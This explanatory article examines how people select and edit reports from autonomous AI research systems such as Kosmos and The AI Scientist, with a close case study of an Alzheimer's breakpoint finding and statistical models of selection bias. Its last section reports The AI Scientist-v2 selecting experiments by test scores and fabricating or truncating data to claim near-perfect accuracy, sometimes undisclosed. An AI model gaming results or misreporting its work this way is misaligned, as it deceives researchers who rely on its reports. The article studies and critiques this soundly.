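# Human Editing of AI-Generated Research Reports

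## What autonomous research systems write, and where people edit it

An autonomous research system is software that uses language models to plan analyses or experiments, run them and write up the results with little human input. Several such systems have appeared since 2024. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas for machine learning studies, writes and runs the code, and drafts a complete manuscript. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions.

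The published version of an autonomous research system's report often differs from what the system wrote. Researchers choose which output to publish, and may retitle, summarise or partly rewrite it. This work, called curation, can correct the report, but it can also result in a published version that describes a different discovery from the one in the system's files.

### From a dataset to a report

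People usually supply the starting material. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the data-to-paper system starts with a dataset and a goal, Kosmos with curated data and an objective, and Google's Co-Scientist with only a research goal.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps in the system of that name, from the company Edison Scientific. The software works in cycles. In each cycle it assigns up to ten tasks, each to an agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. Some agents analyse the data by writing code, and others search the scientific literature. Summaries of their results go into a shared store, the "world model", which the software uses to set the next cycle's tasks. A run is one complete execution on one objective. A trajectory is the record of one agent's work on one task, such as a notebook of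 code and its output. An average Kosmos run contains 166 data-analysis and 36 literature trajectories, with 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers read.

A synthesis step then turns this material into three or four reports, in which each statement cites either a notebook or a publication. The raw report is this text before anyone edits it. It already leaves out most of the run, since each discovery narrative makes about 25 claims and is based on eight or nine trajectories, about four percent of the total.

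Other systems put more checks between the evidence and the text. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that produces a manuscript and a map from its claims to their sources. A separate audit agent looks for numbers, comparisons and conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and the writing agent revises whatever fails. An optional step before drafting sets the manuscript's central thesis and the results to emphasise, so the emphasis may be decided before there is any text to audit.

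### How Nomad arrives at a title

Nomad looks for findings in large document collections, and it splits the writing into steps that an outsider can follow. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, give the sequence. An explorer agent investigates a hypothesis and submits a short statement of what it found, the "insight". A verifier agent, which receives only that statement, splits it into smaller claims and checks each against the same sources. If the score is high enough, report writing begins:

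1. A model reads the whole exchange between explorer and verifier, along with the cited documents, and writes an outline. The outline includes a "throughline", the main argument of the report.
2. A model writes the title and the summary.
3. A model fills in the sections one at a time, with the earlier sections in view.
4. An auditing pass adds missing citations, removes wrong ones and may cut claims that lack support.
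5. A last step condenses the report into a poster, with a headline of 8 to 12 words.

Jia and colleagues derive the title in step 2 from the outline and throughline "rather than from raw evidence" so that it agrees with the report's structure. The evidence has already been condensed into an insight and then an outline, so the title is its third compression.

One run, on reports from the World Health Organization (WHO) and United Nations bodies, started from the hypothesis that public spending on health and care jobs could offset the fall in labour's share of national income as automation spreads, and could bring more young women into work. The explorer found several firm numbers: a WHO projection of 11 million missing health workers by 2030, a World Bank estimate that each health job supports 3.4 others, and a projection of up to 299 million new care jobs. It found no direct figure for labour's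 share of income. According to the paper's synopsis of the exchange, which a model also wrote, the resulting insight was that the spending would bring more jobs, gains for women and young people, and a shift toward work that is hard to automate. The verifier scored the insight 8 out of 10, with the caveat that any offset to the fall in labour's share was still an inference and needed economic modelling.

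The report's title, "Care Economy's Triple Dividend", presents three benefits without showing that one is less secure. In the summary, the third benefit has grown from a shift in the kind of work into "strategic insulation of labour's income share". The caveat appears only as advice to commission modelling, although the instructions for the summary called for the most important qualification. A later section puts the effect at 0.3 percentage points. Each of these steps is a model call, so the claim grew before any human edited it. Judging a person's new title therefore requires comparing it with the trajectories as well as with the machine's old title.

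### Where people step in

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: setting the research area, forming the specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. Curation begins with the third.

People first choose which run to report. Kosmos does not always make the same discoveries when it runs again, and the wording of the objective can change its direction, so a group that runs it repeatedly will have several accounts to choose from. The developers of The AI Scientist-v2, whom Fujimura quotes, "selected the most promising complete output" for submission to a workshop. Fujimura instead reported all five consecutive runs of one system.

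A single run may produce several reports, at more than one stage, so people also have to choose between them. They can also rewrite the text at the top of a report. For a Kosmos finding on Alzheimer's disease, the researchers wrote new titles and summaries themselves and had the system generate a final report from them.

People also correct the body. Lange and colleagues counted the changes to a paper that they produced with The Agentic Scientist and submitted to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Before submission, researchers inserted 664 words into the generated manuscript (17.5 percent of its length) and deleted 405 (10.7 percent). After peer review, they inserted another 1,329 words and deleted another 630. Lange and colleagues describe the second round as clarification that did not change the evidence, although it also added a set of results.

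Such counts are a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. The paper compares two ways of training a neural network to act, a new one (ED-PPO) and a standard one (BP-PPO). In the generated text, the researchers replaced "ED-PPO significantly exceeds BP-PPO" with "ED-PPO performs on par with BP-PPO", a change of a few words that made the claim match the results.

Figures are the last thing people edit. Mitchener and colleagues made the Kosmos plots more legible for publication and state that they did not change the content. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) had a system from the company Explore Science write three psychology manuscripts from one experiment with 288 participants. People then picked among versions of the figures and tables. Wehr and colleagues call the selection of figures cosmetic, and it is if all the versions plot the same data. But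 when they switched off the agents that review the figures, some of the resulting plots omitted data.

People intervene mostly for practical reasons. The three psychology manuscripts run to 7,000 or 8,000 words each, with 10 to 20 figure panels. A Kosmos narrative contains many claims, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that reliably shows which are accurate, new and important, so a specialist has to read them. They also concede that Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret, and that it makes claims that are too strong. Someone has to explain the measures and tone down the claims before outsiders can use the report.

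Quality is uneven too, often within one document. The experts who reviewed the psychology manuscripts praised the clear prose and the statistical methods. They also found "intertrial" spelled two ways, different participant numbers in different sections of one manuscript, a table that gave "Negligible" instead of effect sizes, and a link presented as "novel" without the related research. An editor might fix all of these in one sitting, but only the spelling is a matter of presentation.

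### Presentation edits and claim-changing edits

A presentation edit changes layout, grammar or legibility without changing any claim. A claim-changing edit replaces a claim with a different one or makes it stronger, weaker or broader. Such an edit can be an improvement, as when it corrects a wrong number of participants.

Research on revision made a similar distinction before these systems existed. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) separates edits that keep the meaning (those for fluency, coherence, clarity and style) from edits that add or update information. *Re3* (2024) distinguishes surface edits to grammar and clarity from semantic edits to facts and claims. The survey *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) describes a simplified scheme that starts with the same division.

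These schemes classify shortening differently. *Re3* treats more concise wording as a clarity edit if the meaning is preserved, while the scheme in the survey counts simplification, including the removal of redundancy, as a change in meaning. This makes edits to a curated report hard to classify, because summarising consists largely of leaving things out. *Re3* also puts changes to section titles under "other", which would be a poor fit for a report whose title states the finding. Both schemes sort edits by the writer's intention, whereas the definitions used here compare what the text asserts before and after the edit.

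Instructing a language model to preserve meaning does not ensure that it will. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, asked a model to make single paragraphs of machine-learning papers more convincing while preserving the facts, the strength of the claims and the attribution. One check looked for changes to items such as numbers, equations and citations. In a second check, another model judged whether meaning, scope and claim strength had stayed the same. About 70 percent of the checkable rewrites passed both. In an earlier pilot, none of the 28 rewrites of whole papers passed. The failures altered hedges or statements about novelty, or confused planned work with completed work.

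The rewriter in that experiment was a model, and human editors may well do better. Still, the result suggests that an edit can change the findings without changing the numbers, contrary to a common reassurance.

### Six parts of a claim

A claim has at least six parts that an edit can change separately, so checking each one helps show whether the claim has changed. The table illustrates these parts with an invented study of sleep and recovery from surgery.

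| Part of the claim | Raw report | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Short sleepers took 12 percent longer to heal. | Short sleepers took far longer to heal. |
| Population | Among patients over 65 at one hospital, short sleepers healed more slowly. | Among surgical patients, short sleepers healed more slowly. |
| Relation (association or cause) | Patients who slept less healed more slowly. | Sleeping less slows healing. |
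| Certainty | The effect may begin below six hours of sleep. | The effect begins below six hours of sleep. |
| Novelty | The result agrees with two earlier studies. | No earlier study has found this result. |
| Credit | The system tested an idea that the ward's doctors supplied. | The system discovered the link. |

Edits that change a number are the easiest to catch, because a program can compare the digits in two versions. The same program would miss an edit that turns a correlation into a causal claim, because the change is in the grammar. For example, a copy-editor might shorten "Patients who slept less healed more slowly" to "Sleeping less slows healing." The original allows for a third factor, such as pain, that both disturbs sleep and delays healing, while the shorter version makes lack of sleep the cause.

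One edit can change several parts of a claim at once. Changing "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with" removes both the difference between the two methods (quantity) and the suggestion that a statistical test had confirmed it (certainty). Novelty is often linked to certainty as well. *Re3*'s example of an added claim opens with "These findings constitute the first evidence" and goes on to what a method "could" achieve, combining a bold claim to be first with a cautious claim about the result.

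Research reports in this field need to be careful to credit both software and people. In the ALIFE project, researchers chose the topic, a training method called Error Diffusion, and later moved the best version to new tasks in which a network learns by trial and error. The software devised the technique that let the method handle more than two classes, and it adapted the method to the new tasks, so neither side deserves sole credit for the extension. Earlier scientists also deserve credit, but the generated manuscript omitted the original work on Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. The researchers added the reference by hand.

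## The Kosmos report on Alzheimer's neurons, step by step

Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-out of the research organisation FutureHouse, released Kosmos on 5 November 2025. FutureHouse's earlier system, Robin, could take only a limited number of steps before it ran out of room for new information. The developers added the world model, the shared store of results, so that Kosmos could pursue one objective in a run of up to 12 hours. At launch, a run cost $200.

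Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries as evidence of what Kosmos can do. Three repeat findings that human scientists had already made, and the developers count the other four as new contributions. Discovery 6, on the order in which things go wrong inside neurons in Alzheimer's disease, is the only example under the heading "Kosmos independently develops new methods". It is also the only discovery for which the methods section describes people rewriting the system's titles and summaries.

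### Neurons from ten brains

Tau is a protein that binds to the internal scaffolding of neurons. In Alzheimer's disease it clumps into tangles inside some neurons but not in neighbouring ones. To find out how the two groups differ, researchers at University College London and partner institutes stained brain tissue with an antibody that marks an abnormal form of tau, cut out neurons with a laser, and measured their proteins. Most of the work behind Discovery 6 used pools of 20 neurons, either all tau-positive or all tau-negative, because a pool yields more proteins than a single cell.

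The full account of the dataset, *Spatial Single-Cell Proteomics Reveals Molecular Trajectories Of Tangle-Bearing Neurons In Alzheimer’s Disease* (Foiani, Bourdenx and colleagues, 2026), came out five months after Kosmos. It reports 44 pools from ten donors, with a median of about 5,000 proteins per pool. The donors were all men, aged 63 to 86 at death, and the neurons came from one layer of the prefrontal cortex.

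Tissue taken after death shows each neuron at a single moment, so researchers can't watch a neuron change. Instead, they can use pseudotime, a method that orders samples by similarity so that the order can be interpreted as the stages of a process. Logsdon used it on gene activity in post-mortem brain samples, treating each sample's position as an estimate of its stage of disease. For the neuron pools, the researchers linked each pool to those with the most similar proteins and chose the most clearly tau-negative pool as the start. A program called Palantir then calculated how far each of the other pools was from the start along these links.

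The resulting scale runs from 0 to 1 and has no unit of time. A pool at 0.6 differs more from the starting pool than a pool at 0.3 does, but calling it "later" is an interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues describe the scale as closely reflecting the build-up of tau, but Foiani and colleagues give the correlation as 0.63, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. They also point out that neurons may respond to tau in different ways, rather than all passing through the same stages in the same order.

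The researchers checked the data and computed the pseudotime before Kosmos received either. Their objective asked for a comparison of tau-positive and tau-negative cells, and for mechanisms that contribute to the accumulation of tau. It suggested two ways to order or group the samples: the precomputed pseudotime, or a measure of misfolded tau called MC1. It ended with a request to "propose a sequence of events leading to tau accumulation". So people had supplied both the question about timing and the axis on which to answer it. (They also told Kosmos that each pool held 10 neurons instead of 20, a slip that would not affect the calculations, because each pool counts as one sample either way.)

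### A bend in the line

Kosmos first compared the earliest third of the pools with the latest third. The proteins that were scarcer in the late pools included many from the extracellular matrix, the mesh of proteins that surrounds and supports cells. The London group had already seen this loss in its own analysis, and earlier studies had reported it too. Kosmos added the hypothesis that the matrix proteins decline at an uneven pace, and that the point where the pace changes would show when the matrix fails.

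To test this, the software needed a single number for the state of the matrix in each pool. A network analysis had picked out one matrix protein, fibronectin, as a link to other affected pathways. Kosmos took the ten matrix proteins whose levels rose and fell most closely with fibronectin's and averaged them into a composite score. It then fitted two models to the scores. One was a straight line. The other, a segmented regression, was a line with one bend:

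score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

Here *t* is pseudotime and *k* is the breakpoint. The slope is *b* before the breakpoint and *b + c* after it, so the line is straight if *c* is zero. The software chose the value of *k* that minimized the squared distances between the line and the data. It chose 0.5754, which the paper rounds to 0.58, and the decline was 3.47 times as steep after that point as before it.

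A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone is weak evidence of a bend. An ordinary significance test would overstate that evidence because it ignores the search for the best *k*. The Davies test accounts for the search. It gave p = 0.017, meaning that if the true decline were straight, evidence of a bend at least this strong would appear in about 17 of every 1,000 datasets.

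That is reasonable evidence of a bend, with some weaknesses. Each donor contributed several pools, and pools from one brain probably resemble each other, so 44 pools carry less information than 44 unrelated samples would. Kosmos's objective included accounting for such factors, but Mitchener and colleagues do not report whether the segmented model did. The pseudotime axis also comes from the same protein measurements as the score, so the two are not fully independent, though ten proteins among thousands should have little influence on the axis.

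Pools change from mostly tau-negative to mostly tau-positive at a pseudotime of about 0.5. Because the breakpoint comes later, at 0.58, Mitchener and colleagues suggest that the failure of the matrix is "downstream of tau accumulation", a consequence rather than a cause. However, the score was already falling before the breakpoint, which marks where the decline steepens. The result fits a matrix that begins to weaken before tau appears and then weakens faster. The gap between 0.50 and 0.58 is also small for an axis without a unit of time.

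Other checks support parts of the finding. Repeat analyses by Kosmos's data-analysis agent agreed with it. A different method, which tracked the correlation between score and pseudotime in a moving window of 20 samples, put the change at 0.57. In a separate published gene-activity dataset, the matrix score was lower in neurons with tangles than in those without. That comparison supports the decline but cannot locate a breakpoint, because it compares groups of neurons instead of following them along a continuous axis, as the original analysis did.

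### From two reports to one

The published report on this finding did not come straight from the run. The methods section gives the sequence:

1. The researchers gave Kosmos the dataset and the objective, and the run continued for 35 iterations.
2. The system produced one set of discoveries after iteration 8 and another after iteration 35.
3. The researchers reviewed both and found that the earlier set "presented a more cohesive narrative".
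4. They wrote new titles and summaries for the discoveries, based on the iteration 8 report.
5. They had a final, consolidated report generated from these descriptions and the trajectories of all 35 iterations.

The final report's storyline therefore dates from iteration 8, though people wrote the wording. Its supporting evidence may come from any point in the run, including the trajectories of iterations 9 to 35, which the system produced after the storyline.

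Step 4 uses the plural, and the moving-window method came from a trajectory behind "another discovery of the same Kosmos output", so the researchers probably renamed several findings at once, including the breakpoint. This could also have changed how the findings related to each other.

The central result may well predate both reports. The paper attributes the breakpoint to trajectory 26, and Kosmos runs up to ten tasks per cycle. If the trajectories are numbered in the order the tasks ran, which Mitchener and colleagues do not state, the software probably found the breakpoint within the first eight iterations. In that case, the 27 later iterations added only support or side findings.

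### Two accounts in one paper

The results section gives a simpler history. In it, Kosmos receives the data, compares early with late samples, reasons that a continuous analysis would be more precise, forms a hypothesis, builds the score and finds the breakpoint. The section ends by crediting the system with the ability "to reason and propose unconventional methods". It refers to the methods section for details of the objective and the replication, but does not mention the two reports, the preference for the earlier one, or the new titles and summaries.

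The curation does not contradict the heading "Kosmos independently develops new methods" if "independently" means that the software chose a segmented regression without being told to. The objective does not mention breakpoints, and the version of Kosmos in the paper did not let scientists intervene between cycles. A trajectory with the agent's reasoning and code could confirm that the software made this choice itself. The paper acknowledges that the method is new only in its application. Segmented models are common in data science, but the developers knew of no earlier use of them to date molecular events along a cell's timeline.

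The heading is too strong if "independently" also covers judging that this result deserved attention, or connecting it to the other findings. People compared the two reports, chose the narrative and wrote new descriptions of the discoveries. Most readers would probably take the word in this broader sense, since the paper presents Kosmos as a system that takes research from a dataset to a written discovery.

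The paper's "Scientist-in-the-loop" passage describes scientists preparing the data beforehand and evaluating and interpreting the results afterwards. Neither task includes writing text that goes back into the system's report. The statement of contributions credits named people with curating datasets and evaluating discoveries, but credits nobody with rewriting the titles and summaries.

A smaller mismatch concerns the origin of the moving-window check. According to the results section, the agent proposed it while repeating the analysis, but the methods section describes it as an adaptation from a trajectory behind a different discovery. In both versions the idea came from the software, but at different points in the work. In the second, somebody had to notice a useful method under one finding and apply it to another.

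Edison's launch announcement, by Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks, gives Discovery 6 only one sentence, which says Kosmos developed a new approach "to determine the sequence of molecular events leading to tau accumulation". The finding is one breakpoint in one pathway, and the paper places it after tau accumulation, not before it. Mitchener and colleagues say the approach could produce the full sequence later, once someone applies it to other pathways. The announcement can be read as describing only the method's purpose, but a newcomer would probably think Kosmos had found the sequence. The sentence also doesn't mention the curation.

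Still, the methods section discloses the procedure in the right order and gives the reason for it. Without those few sentences, nobody outside the project could have known that the final report included human writing.

### Fixed results and open choices

The breakpoint of 0.5754, the ratio of the slopes and the p-value all came from code that ran on the data, so new titles could not change them. The final report drew on existing trajectories, so rewriting it required no new calculation. A reader who doubts the breakpoint can check the notebook. Rerunning the notebook was harder at first, because Mitchener and colleagues held the data back for a later paper by Foiani and colleagues, who have since deposited the protein measurements in a public archive.

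The choice of which finding to lead with was open, and it affects how strongly the p-value supports that finding. The Davies test corrects for searching for a breakpoint within one score, but not for searching among scores. Suppose a system tests 20 unrelated pathways that all really decline in a straight line. The chance that at least one shows a bend with p = 0.017 or lower is about 29 percent. The paper does not report how many pathways Kosmos tested this way. The p-value stands as reported if Kosmos tested only the matrix, but it is weaker evidence if Kosmos tested many pathways and people then chose the most striking result.

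The finding could also be named in different ways. The paper's list of reports calls it "Temporal ordering in Alzheimer's disease", which suggests a broader result than a date for one pathway. The researchers may or may not have written this label in step 4.

The curation had its greatest effect on how coherent the system looks. Coherence over long runs is the main advance that its developers claim for Kosmos. They report that the number of valuable findings grows in proportion to the number of cycles, but they tested this only up to 20. The Alzheimer's run went to 35, and the researchers who read both of its reports preferred the one from iteration 8. A reader of the consolidated report sees a clear narrative backed by evidence from 35 iterations and would naturally credit the long run for the clarity, but the researchers' comparison suggests otherwise.

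Rodriques and Hinks describe a tendency that would explain this. In their experience, the longer a run lasts, the more likely Kosmos is to go down a "rabbit hole" after chance correlations or other unpromising leads. They expect that at some length the value of a run might start to fall. The Alzheimer's run fits that description, but it is a single case with other possible explanations. A later report has more material to compress into the same three or four narratives, so it may read less smoothly even if the research behind it was sound. The writing step could also be at fault, and a second attempt might have produced a better text from the same 35 iterations. Also, as far as the paper shows, the people who judged how "cohesive" the reports were knew which report was which and had no stated standard.

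### Gaps in the record

The paper does not include the titles and summaries that the researchers replaced, or mark which words in the final report are theirs. This is the most serious gap, because the researchers could have merely clarified the wording or changed a claim. A title that called the breakpoint "possible" and one that called it "critical" would both fit the description in the methods section.

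The content of the iteration 35 report is equally unclear. It may have told the same story with more digressions, in which case the earlier version was preferred for its style. But if it led with another mechanism, or qualified the breakpoint because of later analyses, choosing iteration 8 set aside the system's more informed conclusion. The system had access to the later trajectories when it wrote the final report, which offers some protection, but it may not have used them to correct the summary people had given it.

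For each discovery, the paper provides one supplementary file and one link to a report on Edison's platform, but it lists no separate entries for the reports from iterations 8 and 35. With those reports and the human-written descriptions, a reader could compare versions to see whether the breakpoint's certainty, scope or place in the story had changed. The notebooks can't replace those two reports because they show how the software computed a result, but not how prominently it first reported it.

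### The follow-up paper

Mitchener and colleagues announced that the complete study would appear in a paper by Foiani and others. Several people worked on both papers. Foiani and colleagues describe how they used Kosmos and reprint its objective, but they do not mention the reports from iterations 8 and 35, the rewriting, or the breakpoint at 0.58. They also look for breakpoints, but apply the idea differently.

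| | Kosmos paper (2025) | Foiani and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the breakpoint analysis | Pools of 20 neurons from ten donors | Single neurons from five of the donors |
| Axis | Pseudotime | Amount of tau in each neuron |
| Quantity modelled | One score averaged from ten matrix proteins | Each protein separately |
| Models compared | A straight line and a line with one bend | Lines with no bend, one or two |
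| Result | A breakpoint at 0.58 | Mostly straight lines, and bends in about 250 proteins |
| Extracellular matrix | A decline that steepens after tau appears | A steady decline as tau rises |
| Origin of the breakpoint idea | Kosmos's own reasoning | Kosmos's suggestions combined with expert evaluation |

The change in the account of the matrix is the most relevant to Discovery 6. Foiani and colleagues list matrix organisation among the pathways that move consistently in one direction as tau accumulates, and contrast these with pathways that change in stages. Kosmos's developers had chosen Discovery 6 to illustrate a staged change. The new account does not refute the original result, because the two axes measure different things, and an average of ten proteins in pooled neurons can show a bend that individual proteins in single cells are too noisy to reveal. But the result would be much stronger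 if it had held up under the new data and method, and the later paper does not report that it did.

The proposed order of events has also changed. The Kosmos paper placed the failure of the matrix after the arrival of tau. However, neurons with little tau were later found to be relatively rich in matrix proteins, which Foiani and colleagues take as a sign that substantial changes begin before the abnormal tau becomes visible. They suggest that the matrix may be part of an early state of vulnerability. The two accounts are compatible if the loss starts early and accelerates later, but summaries of them would give very different impressions.

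When the researchers wrote the study up in full, they also led with a different finding, about how the neuron disposes of damaged proteins. According to their abstract, components of one disposal system, the proteasome, decline early, while the machinery that acidifies another, the lysosome, increases. Disruption of the synapses follows. The matrix does not appear in the abstract. It is normal for the lead to change after months of further work on richer data, but the change shows how much the headline of Discovery 6 depended on a judgement about what mattered.

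The later paper gives people more credit for the breakpoint hypothesis. It describes cycles in which the system's suggestions and expert evaluation together led to the hypothesis, which the researchers then tested with standard methods. This is hard to reconcile with the first account, in which Kosmos reached the idea by its own reasoning, in a version that did not let scientists intervene between cycles. The experts may have contributed between runs, after the run had ended, or with a newer version of the software.

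The descriptions of the input also differ. In the main text of the later paper, Kosmos works on the single-neuron data, but the methods section and the objective both give the pools as the input. The "exact prompt" that Foiani and colleagues print lacks the sentence offering MC1 as a way to group the samples, and its description of the data leaves out the MC1 score. Either they shortened the prompt for publication, or they are describing another run, whose reports would then be different from the two that the researchers compared in 2025.

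## Choosing which runs and reports to publish

A report can mislead readers even if nobody edits it, because readers don't see the rejected alternatives. Autonomous research systems make this selection effect cheap to produce. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the developers of The AI Scientist, put the cost of one of its papers at around $140. At that price, a group can generate ten papers for about $1,400 and publish the one it likes best.

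### The best of ten

Suppose that each report has a true quality, which would become clear only after years of follow-up work. A researcher who reads the report today gives it a score, which equals the true quality plus a judging error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The researcher scores ten reports and publishes the one with the highest score. Its expected score and quality follow in three steps:

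1. The variances of quality and error add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard bell curve is 1.54 on average. Multiplied by 1.41, this gives an average top score of about 2.18.
3. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. On average, then, half of any score comes from quality and half from error, and the top report is truly worth about 1.09.

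With only two reports, the average in step 2 is 0.56 instead of 1.54. The better-looking report then scores 0.80 and is worth 0.40.

| Reports to choose from | Average score of the best-looking report | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Selection helps, since the chosen report is better on average than a typical one. But the gap between its apparent and true quality grows with the number of reports, and grows faster if the reports are hard to judge. If the judging error has a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of ten reports has an average score of 3.44 but an average true quality of only 0.69.

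Readers who see only the winner can misjudge the system as well as the report. Even a reader who knew that the report was worth exactly 1.09 would overrate the system if they took that as typical, because the system's average is 0.

Real reports on one dataset share some of their strengths and flaws, so they differ less from each other than in this simplified case, and choosing among them inflates the winner's score less. The score is still inflated as long as the judge makes some errors.

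### A preference for cohesive stories

The researchers who compared the two Kosmos reports on Alzheimer's neurons preferred the more cohesive one. Whether this standard favours true interpretations depends on how often true and false ones come in cohesive reports. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a probability:

odds after seeing a cohesive report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a report is cohesive if its interpretation is right, divided by the chance that it is cohesive if the interpretation is wrong.

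Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, asked experts to check 102 statements from three of its reports that the developers considered representative. The experts confirmed 85.5 percent of the statements about data analysis and 82.1 percent of those about the literature, but only 57.9 percent of those that interpreted or combined such results. These percentages are consistent with 11 of 19 interpretive or combined statements being correct, so the true rate for such statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

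A probability of 0.58 (unrelated to the breakpoint at 0.58) corresponds to odds of 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38. If cohesion is 1.5 times as common among right interpretations as among wrong ones, the odds rise to 2.07 and the probability to 0.67. With a ratio of 1, cohesion provides no information and the probability stays at 0.58. With a ratio of 0.8, the probability falls to 0.52.

The ratio could be above 1, because a real mechanism should affect several analyses, so results that fit together support each other. But language models write smoothly about true and false findings alike, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. It could even be below 1, because leaving out contradictory results makes a story more cohesive, and early in a run there are fewer such results to report.

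Nobody appears to have measured how common cohesion is among right interpretations compared with wrong ones in machine-written reports. One group of experts could rate the cohesion of many raw reports while another group checks the interpretations. Until someone does this, cohesion is a weak reason to believe a report, though it does make the report readable. Cohesion would have to be almost three times as common among right interpretations to raise the probability that an interpretation is right from 0.58 to 0.80.

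### Three papers for a workshop

The AI Scientist manuscript that passed peer review had already been through several rounds of selection. Its developers submitted it to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe how they arrived at their submissions:

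1. The system generated about 20 research ideas on the workshop's theme. The researchers then changed its instructions to favour real-world fields such as agriculture and public health, and it generated about 20 more.
2. The researchers chose three ideas for their fit with the theme and their potential interest.
3. The system carried out each idea several times from different random starting points, and wrote a complete manuscript each time.
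4. The researchers inspected the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea, judging by "overall coherence and scientific quality".

Nobody edited the text, code or figures of the chosen manuscripts. The description gives no number for step 3, so the three submissions came from an unknown total.

The later Nature paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, lists different criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct. These are closer to pass-or-fail checks than to a search for the best manuscript. The two accounts may emphasise different stages of the process, but the difference matters because choosing the most coherent of several working papers favours lucky runs, whereas discarding papers with broken code or formatting removes failures.

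The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would probably have accepted the successful paper, but the developers withdrew it, as arranged in advance.

That result proves that the system can produce a paper that passes review at this level, which is what Yamada and colleagues set out to show. They state that they did not study "what fraction of the time it can do so", so the selection did no harm for their purpose. The Nature paper adds that without filtering, the same papers would still have existed, along with others, at a greater total cost.

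The result is very weak evidence of how reliable the system is. If each submission had only a 20 percent chance of acceptance, at least one of three would still get in almost half the time. One success in three attempts is statistically compatible with any acceptance rate from about 1 to 91 percent. That range applies only to manuscripts that people had picked, and the ones they passed over would probably have done worse. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could match one acceptance in three at a venue that takes 70 percent of submissions.

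Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair as far as authorship goes, since choosing a paper doesn't make the professor its author. But readers who see only the chosen papers learn little about the average quality of the AI's work.

In their own review of the three papers, the researchers judged only one good enough for the workshop, the same one the reviewers favoured. If they reached this view before they knew the scores, which the preprint does not make clear, their judgement probably also improved the odds when they chose among the random starts. When they inspected the code, they found that about 57 percent of the successful paper's test data overlapped with its training data, which could make its results unreliable. The reviewers' comments, as the preprint summarises them, do not mention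 the overlap.

When Sakana AI announced the Nature paper, it accurately described the submissions as "unedited" but did not explain how people had chosen them. The average quality of the system's papers would be better evidence of its reliability. The Nature paper includes such averages, scored by an automated reviewer, and papers from recent models come close to the borderline for a workshop. However, the reviewer is itself a language model, and its balanced accuracy in predicting acceptance of recent conference papers was 66 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

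### Software that chooses its own results

The system may have already selected among its experiments before anyone sees a report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for this in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. Both run many experiments and use a language model to pick the most promising one to develop or report.

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one part of their data, compare versions of it on a second part (the validation data), and keep a third part (the test data) for a single final measurement. If they choose a version because of its test score, that score is inflated in the same way as the score of the best-looking of ten reports.

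Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle that the language models could not have seen, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They had each system carry out research projects on it. From the logs of each project, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Each system's selection step made 200 choices from the original sets and 200 from the reversed sets.

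| How often the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate with the best training and validation results | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The candidate with the worst training and validation results | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores differed between the two versions, so they must have caused the shift. The AI Scientist-v2 picked the worst candidate almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score. The reversed sets are artificial, because a model that does badly in training rarely does very well on the test. The experiment therefore measures how strongly test scores influence the choice, not how much they inflate the results in a typical paper.

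Choosing the best-looking result can favour a faulty one, as a related experiment by Luo and colleagues illustrates. They secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test data, so a legitimate method could score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 percent. Luo and colleagues found that in all four, the system had cut down the supplied data or made up its own, and the final papers sometimes did not disclose this. A person who published the run with the highest accuracy would have picked one of those four.

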